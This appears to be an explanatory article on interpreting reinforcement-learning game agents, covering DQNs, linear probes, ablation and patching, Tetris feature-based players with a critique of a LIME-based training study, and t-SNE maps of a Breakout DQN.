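# Explaining game-playing reinforcement-learning agents through concepts and their neural implementations

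## What a deep Q-network is and what counts as explaining one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error, observing an environment, acting in it and receiving rewards. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network turns the observations into actions. Games have been the main testing ground because they come with a score and a computer can play them millions of times. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next, until the rewards go up. No one writes the network's rules by hand, and the finished weights are unlabeled. Researchers who work on explaining these agents try to find out whether the terms a person would use for a game (where the ball is, which gap to keep open, which box goes where) also describe what happens inside the network, and which parts of the network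 are responsible.

The deep Q-network, or DQN, is one of the oldest of these agents and one of the easiest to describe.

### From rewards to Q-values

At each time step the game is in some state $s$, the agent picks an action $a$, and a reward $r$ comes back, a single number that is often zero. The rule by which the agent picks is its policy. A good policy maximises the discounted return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, each shrunk according to how far off it lies:

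$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point earned 100 steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as a point earned immediately.

The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing as well as possible afterwards. An agent with the correct Q-values would have an easy life, since it could look up every action and take the one with the highest number. Q-learning is a way of getting there from bad guesses. It rests on the fact that a correct Q-value must equal, on average, the reward that follows at once plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. So after each move the agent can form a target,

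$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward it has just received, $s'$ is the state the game has moved into, $a'$ runs over the actions available there, and the max takes the highest of their current Q-values. Suppose the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the best next action has a Q-value of 5. The target is then 5.5. If the agent's estimate for the move was 5, it was half a point too low, and training nudges it upwards. When the game is over there is no next state, and the target is just $r$.

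A table of Q-values is impractical for a game played from screen images, because almost every screen is new. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) therefore trained a network to output the Q-values. Its input was the last four screens of an Atari game, because a single screen would not show which way a ball is moving. Each screen was in grey and scaled down to 84 by 84 pixels. The network began with two convolutional layers, in which small filters slide over the image and respond to local patterns. The first had 16 filters and the second had 32. A layer of 256 units followed, and then one output for each action, of which there were 4 to 18 depending on the game. The network had roughly 680,000 weights, nearly all of them on the connections into the layer of 256.

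During training, the agent took either a random action or the action with the highest Q-value. The probability of a random action fell from 1 at the start to 0.1 after a million frames. The agent stored each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a memory that held the latest million frames. At each step it drew 32 stored transitions at random, computed the target for each, and adjusted the weights slightly to reduce the squared difference between target and output. The agent is called model-free because this procedure doesn't build a model of how the game responds to a move. After ten million frames per game, it did better than all earlier learning methods on six of seven Atari games, and better than an expert human player on three.

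During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. Their network's Q-values therefore estimate something closer to a discounted count of scoring events than to points. If an explanation says that the agent goes for one target because it is worth more points, it cannot be right as it stands, since both targets gave the same reward during training.

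DQN is no longer the strongest method. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), an agent with a meta-controller had succeeded in 57 Atari games by 2020. Many later agents also do not use Q-values. An actor-critic agent has two outputs, a policy (a probability for each action) and a value $V(s)$, which estimates the return from the state as a whole. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016), the two outputs typically come from one convolutional network and share every layer but the last. The value output, the critic, is used to evaluate the moves of the policy output, the actor. Training makes a move more probable if its advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is positive, meaning that the move leads to a higher return than $V(s)$, and less probable if the advantage is negative.

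A DQN estimates a value for every action, so a researcher can ask what raised the value of "left" above that of "right". An actor-critic network outputs preferences among actions, without estimating each action's value, and a single value estimate for the state. Because both outputs share layers, an activation may strongly affect the value estimate but barely affect the choice of action. The best-studied agents on the platform game CoinRun, on mazes and on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban are all actor-critic networks.

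### Concepts, and three claims about them

It is true but uninformative to say that an agent went left because Q(left) was 4.2 and Q(right) was 3.9. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain the whole policy, a particular stretch of play, or a single action. A fair number of them fit a readable model, often a decision tree, to imitate the network's choices. Such a model can be useful, but it may match the network on every screen tested and still reach its choices by a different computation. Explanations based on concepts and their neural implementation describe the network itself.

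In this line of work, a concept is a function from game states to labels. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Sokoban, where the player has to push four boxes onto four target squares. The concept is the number of empty targets, and the function labels each board one, two, three or four. "The agent is being careful" becomes a concept only when somebody writes down a rule that sorts states into careful and careless ones. Labels can also depend on the agent and on what happens later in the game. Another concept in the paper labels each square with the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or "never", so nobody can fill in the labels until the episode has ended.

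In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The claim that a DQN "knows" the ball's direction can mean three things. It may mean that the direction is decodable, so that a simple classifier can read it from the activations of some layer. It may mean that the network uses the direction, so that changing those activations to represent another direction makes the paddle go elsewhere. Or it may mean that researchers know which weights compute the direction, including the filters that compare the ball's position across the four screens and the connections that carry the result to the Q-values. People often conflate these claims, but each requires different evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a layer can hold information left over from earlier processing that nothing downstream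 reads. It adds that finding where a change has the most effect does not explain how the information arises there.

### Probes and what to compare them with

The usual instrument for decodability is the linear probe. Let $g$ be the list of activations at some place in the network for one input. The probe has one weight vector $w_k$ for each label $k$, and computes a score

$$l_k = w_k^\top g,$$

that is, it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The label with the highest score is the probe's prediction. Researchers run the agent for many episodes, record activations, attach the correct labels, and fit the $w_k$ while the agent's own weights stay fixed. A probe can be tiny. With 32 activations for each square of a Sokoban board and five labels (four directions and "never") it has 160 parameters, which leaves little room to learn the concept by itself.

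Whether a probe's accuracy is high or low depends on what it is compared with. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) raises this question about a probe that is right 87.8% of the time. If 85% of squares carry the label "never", a probe that always predicts "never" is nearly as good. Bush and colleagues met this problem in Sokoban and reported a score that weights all labels equally. A baseline probe trained on the raw input tests whether the network has made the information easier to decode. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe on a Breakout network tells with 97% accuracy whether the ball is in the left half of the screen. If the same kind of probe does equally well on the raw pixels, the trained network has added nothing. But if a probe predicts where the ball will land with 90% accuracy from the network's activations and only 60% from the pixels, the network has made the landing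 point easier to decode. Another baseline uses a network with random weights, and Belinkov cites several studies in which even random networks held a good deal of decodable information.

Researchers disagree about how powerful the probe should be. A more flexible probe, with layers of its own, usually scores higher, and some researchers hold that only the most powerful probe gives a fair estimate of the information present. But such a probe may compute the concept itself or memorise the labels. To check for memorising, Hewitt and Liang shuffled the labels at random and measured how well a probe could learn them. According to Belinkov, linear probes tended to do much better on the real labels than on the random ones, and nonlinear probes showed a smaller gap. For explaining agents, the case for simple probes seems stronger, because the aim is to learn what the network has made easy to read.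 When the network sees the full board, a concept may be computable from the activations even if the network hasn't made it easy to read.

### Ablation and activation patching

A probe cannot show that the network uses the information the probe decodes, however good its baselines are. Showing that requires changing the network and observing what happens.

Ablation removes a part. Suppose one channel of the Breakout network, meaning the grid of activations that one filter produces, lights up wherever the ball is. Set the whole channel to zero and let the agent play: if the paddle stops following the ball, the channel mattered. A finer version removes only a direction in the space of activations. If $w$ is the direction that a probe found for a concept with two labels, then

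$$\tilde{g} = g - \frac{g^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

is the same list of activations with the component along $w$ taken out. Both versions have a weakness on each side. Zero may be a value the rest of the network never met in training, so that play collapses for reasons that have little to do with the ball; some researchers put in the average activation instead. And if nothing happens, that proves less than it seems to. As Barez and colleagues note, a second copy of the information, or another pathway, may have kept the behaviour going.

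Activation patching replaces activations rather than removing them. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies some activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run's output moves towards the first's. For a DQN, a natural measure is the gap between two Q-values before and after the patch.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested a vision transformer trained to count black shapes. The model cuts an image into patches and carries a list of activations for each patch through its layers, along with one extra list, the class token, from which it takes the answer. One image had shapes A and B, and the other had only A. Copying B's activations into the empty place in the one-shape run changed the count from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. Surprisingly, copying A's activations from the two-shape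 run into the one-shape run also changed the count from 1 to 2 when done in the middle layers, even though A is in both images. Those activations evidently carried information about the whole image.

Huang and Chang then compared probing with patching, and the results did not match. In the middle layers, patching a shape's activations could flip the answer, but probes recovered the count from them only poorly. In the last layers, probes on the shape's activations were over 90% accurate, but patching them had no effect. Probes on the class token also passed 90% by the middle layers, although the token had no causal effect until the end. The experiment used one small network and 20 pairs of artificial images, so it doesn't show how common such mismatches are. It does show that a network can depend on activations from which a linear probe recovers very little, so decodability can't be treated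 as the weakest of the three claims, implied by the other two.

Understanding the weights is harder than either. It requires tracing a computation from connection to connection, then showing that the behaviour breaks without those connections and that they can produce it largely on their own. Barez and colleagues estimate that such accounts, mostly of language models, usually explain 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour.

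### Tools from image classifiers and language models

Saliency maps are one of three further tools that were first developed outside research on game-playing agents. A saliency map is a heatmap over the input that shows how much each part affects the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes. Saliency maps are popular and take little computation, but Barez and colleagues report that different methods can disagree about the same prediction and that some produce maps that are insensitive to the network's weights. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an overview of work on agents, recommends using saliency maps only to form hypotheses, which then have to be settled by other means.

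Feature visualisation starts from noise and alters the pixels step by step until a chosen unit or channel responds as strongly as possible. The resulting image is meant to show what that unit or channel detects. The method has produced recognisable textures and object parts on image classifiers, but it worked less well on the CoinRun agent.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates a vector of activations $h$ as $Dz$, where $D$ is a large dictionary of directions and only a few entries of $z$ are nonzero. It recently became popular through work on language models, where many of the directions each seem to represent one thing. Its known faults include dictionary entries that are almost never active (10 to 50% of them in a badly tuned autoencoder) and directions that change with the random seed.

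### Why an agent might not behave like a classifier

It isn't obvious that any of this should carry over to agents. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), a case study of language-model agents on web pages, notes that most successful explanations of a network's internals come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. An agent's actions affect what it sees next. If a researcher ablates a channel for one screen, the change in the Q-values is the effect of that channel on that screen. If the channel stays off for a whole game, the agent faces positions within a few moves that it would otherwise never have reached, and a fall in the score combines the effect of the missing channel with the effect of those positions.

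The training data depend on the agent's behaviour too. Mnih and colleagues describe how an agent whose best move is currently "left" will collect mostly examples from the left-hand side, and how the examples shift when "right" becomes the best move. The targets also change during training because they are computed from the network's own Q-values, whereas the labels in a photograph dataset stay fixed. A finished agent might therefore contain components that served an earlier policy but no longer affect its play. A probe would detect such components even though ablating them would have no effect.

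Time also makes an agent harder to explain than a classifier. A classifier's reason for answering "cat" must be somewhere in the image, but an agent's reason for a move may be a reward that arrives thousands of steps later or a move it is going to make, and neither can be highlighted in the pixels. This is why concepts labelled from later steps in the game, such as the next push of a box, are useful.

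Finally, game images vary much less than photographs. Pong, for example, has two paddles, a ball and a plain background. This lack of variety means that distinct properties tend to be correlated. A good Pong player keeps its paddle level with the ball, so a probe for the ball's height can succeed by using the paddle's height instead. Only screens where the two heights differ will reveal this. A researcher with access to the simulator can make such screens by moving the ball and leaving everything else unchanged, which is much harder to do with photographs.

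### The open questions in early 2023

A list of open problems in interpretability from early 2023 shows how little was known about agents then. It came from a specialist in language models who disclaimed any expertise in reinforcement learning and could name only two main attempts to reverse-engineer an agent. Its main questions were how far agents model their environment rather than relying on many rules of thumb, whether model-free and model-based agents differ much in this, and whether agents explicitly represent their future actions and, if so, what the circuit for that would look like. The question about future actions has since been answered positively for at least one model-free agent, the Sokoban player of Bush and colleagues, who looked for signs that it forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them.

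One suggestion in the same list is to divide an agent's network into sensing, analysis and action. Sensing turns pixels into things like the position and speed of a ball, analysis works out what to do, and action converts the result into a button press. These need not be separate layers, and some sensing may well happen in the same layer as analysis. In a Tetris player, sensing would have to find the falling piece and the outline of the stack, analysis to rank the places where the piece could land, and action to turn the best of them into the highest Q-value.

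## Tetris: from board features to a choice of placement

In Tetris, pieces made of four square cells fall one at a time into a grid 10 columns wide and 20 rows high. The player can rotate each piece and shift it sideways as it falls. A full row disappears, and the game ends when the stack leaves no room for the next piece. Programmers have built two kinds of DQN for this game. The common open-source kind receives a few numbers that describe a board, such as its number of holes, and outputs a value for that board. The other kind receives the raw grid and must compute anything about holes or heights that its play depends on.

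### A network that only scores boards

Lagiokapa, Loupas and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Gaming Strategy through Explainability in Tetris*, used a typical feature-based network, adapted from an open-source program. Its four inputs are:

- lines cleared, the number of full rows that the placement removed;
- holes, the number of empty cells with a filled cell somewhere above them in the same column;
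- bumpiness, the sum of the height differences between neighbouring columns;
- total height, the sum of the heights of all the columns.

These numbers pass through two layers of 64 units, and a single output unit gives the value. The first layer has 320 parameters, the second has 4,160 and the output has 65, for a total of 4,545. The Atari network of Mnih and colleagues had about 150 times as many.

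A network like this can't pick a move by itself, because it has only one output and no part of it represents left, right or rotate. According to the README of *tetris-ai*, an open-source player listed in the code index Ecosyste.ms, the program chooses by comparing placements. For each new piece, it collects the boards that all the possible placements would produce, runs each board's features through the network, and plays the placement whose board gets the highest output.

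Ordinary code lists the possible placements. In Tetris Gymnasium, a Tetris environment for reinforcement learning, two nested loops go through every column and all four rotations. For each combination, the program lowers the piece until it would collide with something, adds it to the board, deletes any full rows and appends the resulting board to a list. On a 10-column grid, the square piece has 9 different placements, the straight, S and Z pieces have 17, and the T, L and J pieces have 34.

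Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) use the term "afterstate" for the board after a piece has landed and before the next one arrives. Each placement leads to exactly one afterstate, so the afterstate's value can replace the placement's Q-value. Afterstate values also seem easier to learn. Chen and colleagues compared a single-layer network that scored afterstates from 9 inputs with one that scored actions from 48. The afterstate network played much better, though they ran only two trials.

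This division of labour makes it easy to tell why the network has access to a concept and how the player looks ahead, which are both hard to determine for other agents. The network has access to the number of holes because a programmer wrote a function that counts them. The player looks ahead by one placement because the program tries every placement in an exact copy of the game. The program plans in the sense that it weighs the predicted consequences of several possible actions, but a researcher would not find this planning inside the network, which receives only one board at a time.

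The design of *tetris-ai* also rules out some explanations that would sound natural to anyone watching. Its programmer tried further inputs, including the current piece and the next one, but dropped them after finding that the four were enough. Because the network receives no information about the next piece, this player never leaves a gap because a long piece is coming.

In *tetris-ai*, the training target for a board is the reward of the next placement plus the discounted value of the board that placement produces. This is the DQN target adapted to afterstates. A board's value therefore covers only future points, and the program doesn't add the points a placement earns for clearing a line when it compares placements. If the player prefers a placement that clears a line, that preference must come from the state of the resulting board or from the network's learned response to the lines-cleared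 input.

### Where the features came from

All four inputs of the open-source DQN were in use by 2002, long before anyone trained a deep network on Tetris. *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (Algorta and Şimşek, 2017) traces these features to 1996, when Tsitsiklis and Van Roy scored boards by the number of holes and the height of the tallest column. Their program cleared about 30 lines per game on a grid of 16 rows. In the same year, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis added the height of every column and the differences in height between neighbouring columns, and their program cleared about 2,800 lines. In 2002, Lagoudakis and colleagues used the number of holes, the mean height, the summed height differences and the number of cleared lines. The summed differences are the same as bumpiness, and total height is ten times the mean height.

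The biggest jump came from a person tuning numbers by hand. Pierre Dellacherie, a self-declared average Tetris player, chose six features and found weights for them by trial and error:

$$\text{score} = -4\,(\text{holes}) - \text{wells} - \text{row transitions} - \text{column transitions} - \text{landing height} + \text{eroded cells}$$

Wells are narrow gaps that are open at the top and have filled cells on both sides, and deeper wells count for more. A transition is a change between filled and empty cells along a row or column. Landing height is the height at which the piece comes to rest, and the eroded cells feature favors placements where the piece's cells help complete rows, which then disappear. This rule cleared 660,000 lines per game on average, and according to Algorta and Şimşek, the best artificial player until 2008 was hand-made. Thiery and Scherrer then added two more features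 about holes and used a search procedure to choose the weights, which raised the average to 35 million lines. Boumaza reached the same figure in 2009 with an evolutionary algorithm, which found weights very close to Dellacherie's. Gabillon and colleagues reached 51 million in 2013.

These totals are rough. When Chen and colleagues replayed two sets of weights published by Gabillon and colleagues, they averaged 54 and 75 million lines on the full grid, compared with 29 and 51 million originally. They could play only ten games per set, and the standard deviation of the scores was nearly as large as the mean. On a 10 by 10 grid, where games are short enough to play 10,000 of them, the old and new averages differed by no more than about 3%.

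A few features go a long way in Tetris because most placements can be rejected without weighing one feature against another, as 2016 work cited by Algorta and Şimşek shows. The median number of placements for a piece is 17. It falls to three after discarding every placement that is worse than some other on at least one feature and better on none, and to one under a stronger version of the same test. Quite different weights will therefore agree on a great many placements, so a formula that correctly predicts a network's choices is weak evidence about how the network trades holes against height.

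Reading the weights directly can also mislead, because each weight measures the effect of one feature with the others held fixed. One of the two sets that Chen and colleagues reprint, for nine features, gives holes a weight of +0.95. But the same set gives −9.65 to each row that contains a hole and −3.31 to each column transition. A newly buried hole usually adds one such row and two such transitions, so the player strongly avoids holes despite the positive weight.

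### Two placements on a small board

The same problem is easier to see with only four features. In this example, the agent must place a square piece on a board with no holes and six columns of heights 3, 3, 2, 3, 3 and 0. The diagram shows two options, with the new piece marked O and a buried empty cell marked x.

```
row     on columns 1 and 2     on columns 2 and 3
 5         O O . . . .            . O O . . .
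 4         O O . . . .            . O O . . .
 3         # # . # # .            # # x # # .
 2         # # # # # .            # # # # # .
 1         # # # # # .            # # # # # .
```

If the piece is placed on columns 1 and 2, it sits flat and the heights become 5, 5, 2, 3, 3, 0. The total height is 18, the bumpiness is 0 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 3 = 7, and there are no holes. If the piece is placed on columns 2 and 3, it rests on column 2 and covers an empty cell in column 3, and the heights become 3, 5, 5, 3, 3, 0. The total height is 19, the bumpiness is 2 + 0 + 2 + 0 + 3 = 7, and there is one hole. Neither placement clears a row. In the order lines, holes, bumpiness and height, the network receives (0, 0, 7, 18) for the first board and (0, 1, 7, 19) for the second.

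Because lines and bumpiness are equal, the pair comes close to isolating the network's response to a hole. It doesn't get all the way there, since the height has changed too. A linear formula shows how much this can matter. Stevens and Pradhan, in *Playing Tetris with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took one from an earlier Tetris project:

$$-0.51\,(\text{height}) + 0.76\,(\text{lines}) - 0.36\,(\text{holes}) - 0.18\,(\text{bumpiness})$$

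The formula can choose placements without a neural network, and the university course page *Building a tetris AI* shows how to build a player of the same form. The formula gives −10.44 to the flat placement and −11.31 to the one with the hole. The hole accounts for 0.36 of the 0.87 difference and the extra unit of height for 0.51, so more than half of what looks like a penalty for holes is a penalty for height.

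Choosing another pair of placements won't separate holes from height, because the total height of a board's columns always equals its filled cells plus its holes. Every piece adds four cells, so among placements that clear the same number of rows, each additional hole adds one unit of total height.

An intervention on the inputs can. If $V$ is the network's output, the response to the hole alone is

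$$V(0, 1, 7, 18) - V(0, 0, 7, 18),$$

and the response to the height alone is $V(0,0,7,19) - V(0,0,7,18)$. With a linear formula these two add up to the difference between the real boards. With hidden layers they need not, since a network may respond more strongly to a hole when the stack is already high. The way to find out is to repeat the comparison at different heights. With only four inputs it is even feasible to hold two of them fixed and plot the output over the whole range of the other two.

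As with ablations, however, the altered input may be one that never came up in training. Each piece adds four cells and each cleared row removes six (ten on the full grid), so the number of filled cells is always even. A total height of 18 with one hole would require 17 filled cells, so it can't occur. The network's output there is probably sensible, because real cases lie on either side, but the network was never trained on such a case. Changing the number of holes by two, from (0, 0, 7, 18) to (0, 2, 7, 18), avoids the problem.

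### LIME and an attempt to train with explanations

Lagiokapa and colleagues measured the same kind of sensitivity with LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. LIME explains a single output of a complicated model by fitting a simple model in its neighbourhood. For a board with features $x$, it makes many altered copies $z$, runs each through the network $f$, and looks for the numbers $b$ and $w$ that make

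$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - b - w^\top z\bigr)^2$$

as small as possible. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ gives more say to copies that are close to the original. The explanation is the list $w$, which has one number per feature and describes how the output rises or falls with that feature near this board. Applied to the linear formula above, LIME would return its four weights whatever the board. For a network, $w$ can change from board to board. The usual version alters each feature without regard to the others, so many of its copies describe boards that can't exist.

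Lagiokapa and colleagues wanted to know whether changing an agent's explanations would change how it plays. They first trained two ordinary DQNs, one as a teacher and one as a control. They then trained two students with an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Let $E$ be the squared difference between the student's LIME attributions and the teacher's. The convergent student minimised the usual DQN loss plus $E$, which rewards attributions like the teacher's. The divergent student minimised the usual loss plus $1/(E + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, so the added term became very large if its attributions matched the teacher's.

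Each agent trained until it scored about 500,000 points. The four then played 3,000 games from boards sampled from another agent's play and 3,000 from an empty board. A game lasted at most 200 moves, and all four agents got the same sequence of pieces. Lagiokapa and colleagues concluded that the extra terms had shaped the agents' strategies. In their reading, the divergent student became aggressive, building tall stacks and often clearing several lines at once, while the convergent student's style fell between that of the divergent student and that of a cautious teacher. They call the findings preliminary.

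The control agent gives reason to doubt this. The table compares the teacher with each of the other agents in the games that began from sampled boards. Each entry is a t-value (the average difference per game divided by its standard error), and a negative value means the teacher's figure was lower.

| Measure | Teacher against control | Teacher against divergent student | Teacher against convergent student |
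|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-line clears | −58.66 | −56.39 | −32.90 |
| Holes | 17.82 | −6.42 | 13.59 |
| Bumpiness | −27.57 | −8.30 | −37.92 |
| Height | −4.41 | −27.75 | −2.30 |
| Total score | −17.91 | −17.42 | −11.11 |

The control had no explanation term in its loss, yet it differed from the teacher in multi-line clears as much as the divergent student did. With 3,000 pairs of games, both t-values correspond to a difference of a little over one standard deviation. The t-values were similar for games that started from an empty board (−64.58 and −60.97). The control and the divergent student differed little from each other in multi-line clears (t = 2.26), and their total scores did not differ significantly. The teacher may simply have turned out unusually cautious.

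Bumpiness and holes fit the proposed explanation even less well. On both measures, the student trained to match the teacher's attributions ended up further from the teacher than the student trained to diverge from them. Height best supports the explanation given by Lagiokapa and colleagues. The divergent student built taller stacks than all three other agents, and the two ordinary agents differed only slightly in stack height. But there was only one divergent student, and another trained with the same loss might have built low stacks.

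The very small p-values show only that two particular networks play differently, and playing more games would make the p-values even smaller. A loss term affects training, so the relevant sample size for measuring its effect is the number of agents trained with each loss, which was one here. Training ten agents per loss, each from a different random seed, would show whether the differences between losses exceed the differences between runs.

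The extra term may also have had no effect on the students. Standard LIME software returns plain numbers with no link back to the network's weights, so a term built from them raises the loss without changing how training adjusts the weights. LIME can be written to keep this link, because $w$ is a weighted sum of the network's outputs, but Lagiokapa and colleagues don't say whether they did this. If they didn't, the four networks they compared were all ordinary DQNs.

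### Players that receive the raw grid

A programmer supplied all of the feature-based player's concepts, so there is little to discover about them. A player that learns from the raw board would be more interesting, but getting one to play well has been hard. Stevens and Pradhan trained a convolutional DQN on images of the game, scaled down to one pixel per cell. One version had 13 outputs, one for each combination of four rotations and three sideways movements, plus one for dropping the piece. It learned almost nothing, and when trained on game points it survived only 1.05 times as long as random play and scored zero on average. Stevens and Pradhan point out that the agent can undo almost any single movement, and that many movements separate a good decision from its reward.

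They then had the program generate the board that would result from each possible placement and used the network only to score these boards, as in the feature-based players. Starting from random weights, with game points as the reward, the network had an average score of 0.1. The average rose to 18 when the reward was the change in the value of the formula quoted above, which combines four hand-made features. The formula playing without a network averaged about 200, more than ten times the score of their best raw-board network.

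In 2017 Algorta and Şimşek could not name a deep-learning system that played Tetris well from raw input, and much of the later work still uses features. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a network with 250 hidden units that received 20 hand-made features and averaged 4,900 points on a 10 by 10 grid. Chen and colleagues still called the raw grid impractical as input in 2026. The hobby project *tetris ai* (2026) gives its DQN column heights and holes to save training time and keep the network simple.

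Weichart and Hartl (2024) introduced Tetris Gymnasium in *Piece by Piece* and trained DQNs both there and in the Atari version of Tetris, using a script written for Atari games. Both agents improved with training, but Weichart and Hartl were testing the environment and did not rate the agents' play or examine the networks. A literature search in December 2026 found no study that applied probes, saliency maps or circuit analysis to a Tetris network playing from the raw board.

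### An illustration: how one could study a raw-board player

The plan below is hypothetical and has not been carried out. It assumes a trained convolutional DQN that receives the raw grid, presses one button at a time and plays well. The table lists four concepts one could look for, from least to most interesting.

| Concept | Label | Baseline | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece location | Column of the falling piece's leftmost cell | The same probe on the raw grid | Patch in activations from a run with the piece two columns further left |
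| Hole | For each empty cell, whether a filled cell lies above it | The same probe on the raw grid and on an untrained network | Fill the buried cell in the grid and compare Q-values |
| Landing place | Column and rotation in which the piece comes to rest | Probes on the raw grid, on an untrained network and on the Q-values alone | Shift activations towards another column and record where the piece lands |
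| Open column | The column that stays free until a straight piece drops into it, or "none" | A probe on the ten column heights | Shift activations towards another column and count the pieces that land in each |

Successfully probing for the falling piece's location, the obvious first test, would mean little. In Tetris Gymnasium, the observation includes a separate grid with a 1 wherever the falling piece is and a 0 everywhere else. A linear probe can read the piece's column directly from that grid, so this baseline would do as well as a probe on the activations. Patching the activations would be more informative.

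Identifying holes takes a little more computation, because the label depends on a combination of cells. The raw grid also allows a cleaner experiment on holes than the four-number player does, because a researcher can remove a hole by filling the buried cell without changing any column height. Filling two such cells at once keeps the total number of filled cells even.

As with the next push of a box in Sokoban, the landing place can only be labelled after the agent has acted. The probe should be tested when the piece appears, because shortly before the piece lands, its current column is almost enough to predict the landing place. In Tetris Gymnasium, pieces always appear at the top centre, so a piece's starting position carries no information about where it will go.

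Even then, some of the answer is easy to guess. Pieces tend to go where the stack is low, and a probe on the raw grid will detect that pattern. Probing the untrained network is a second check, which worked well for Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) recounts that probes recovered the board from the trained network but failed on a copy with random weights. For Tetris, the Q-values are another baseline. If "left" has the highest Q-value, the piece will probably land on the left, and a probe could score well from that alone. A probe would be more impressive if it could tell column 1 from column 3 in positions where the first button is "left" either way.

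To test whether the network uses the landing place, a researcher could take the direction that the probe found for column 8, subtract the direction for column 2, and add the result to the activations in positions where the piece would otherwise go to column 2. If the network does use the landing place, the piece should now land in column 8. If it lands in some other column, the change may only have disrupted the network, and random changes of the same size would show how often that happens. The researcher would have to repeat the change at every step of the fall, because a plain DQN computes its activations from the current observation alone. A positive result would be evidence of look-ahead, but establishing planning would also require signs that the network compares several landing places.

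The open column comes closest to what a human player would call a strategy. Many versions of Tetris give extra points for clearing four rows at once, which requires dropping a straight piece into a deep gap. Skilled players therefore build up nine columns and keep the tenth free. Once the gap is deep, a probe trained on the ten column heights alone will find it. Earlier positions are more informative because the stack is still nearly flat and the heights don't yet show which column will stay free.

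An agent that gets one point per row, however many it clears at once, has little reason to keep a column open. As a further control, researchers could therefore train the same network under both scoring rules and run the same probe on each agent. If the probe did equally well on both, it would probably be picking up the shape of the stack. They could also use the simulator to fill the open column to the level of its neighbours and let the agent play on. An agent with a general strategy of keeping a column open should start to keep another one free, while one that had only learned to avoid the rightmost column would go on avoiding it.

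## Breakout and other Atari games: heatmaps and maps of states

An Atari DQN receives only pixels, so if it uses a concept such as "gap in the wall", it must have learned to compute that concept. The most famous claim that a DQN learned such a concept is about Breakout. *From Pixels to Actions* (2015), a Google Research blog post about a DQN that beat earlier learning methods in 43 of 49 games, described how the agent learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the brick wall so that the ball could knock out bricks from behind.

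Tunnelling through the wall is a good strategy in Breakout. While the ball bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall, the agent scores quickly, which discounting favours, and can't lose the ball. But a network could learn this strategy in several ways. It may recognise tunnels wherever they are and aim at them. It may have learned only that sending the ball to the far left pays off, in which case it would produce tunnels without representing them. Or it may return the ball in a regular pattern that happens to wear away one column first.

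### A map of a DQN's activations

Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, looked for the strategy in the network's last hidden layer. They let a trained DQN play Breakout and recorded the layer's 512 activations in 120,000 game states. They first compressed each list of 512 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Then they used t-SNE, a method for drawing such data as points on a plane. It turns the distances between activations into a similarity $p_{ij}$ for each pair of states, which is high only for close neighbours. It also computes a similarity from the points' positions $y_i$ on the plane,

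$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}},$$

and moves the points around to make $\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$ as small as possible. This sum grows a lot when close neighbours end up far apart, and only a little when dissimilar states end up close together. The map is therefore a fair guide to which states are neighbours and a poor guide to how far apart two clusters are.

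t-SNE maps have no labels, so to interpret theirs, Zahavy and colleagues wrote code that extracted the positions of the paddle and ball, the ball's direction, the number of missing bricks, and whether a tunnel existed (approximated as at least one fully cleared column). They coloured the points by these features and identified nine clusters. In clusters 1 to 3, which differ in the ball's position and direction, the agent is digging a tunnel on the left. The value estimate rises as fewer bricks remain in the way. Once the tunnel is open, the agent moves on to clusters 4 to 7, which differ mainly in whether the ball is above or below the bricks. Clusters 8 and 9 contain the ends and beginnings of games. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that the DQN had learned a two-stage policy, with tunnel digging as a sub-policy that has its own start and end.

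Much of this order would appear in the map even if the network had no such policy. Bricks don't come back until the wall is renewed, so until then any agent can only move from states without a tunnel to states with one. The Q-values are weighted sums of the 512 activations, so states with very different Q-values must also differ in their activations. Screens with a tunnel also look different from screens without one. A map drawn from the raw pixels, or from an untrained network, would show how much of the grouping comes from the images alone, but the procedure of Zahavy and colleagues has no such baseline and ends with a fifth step called "Analyze manually".

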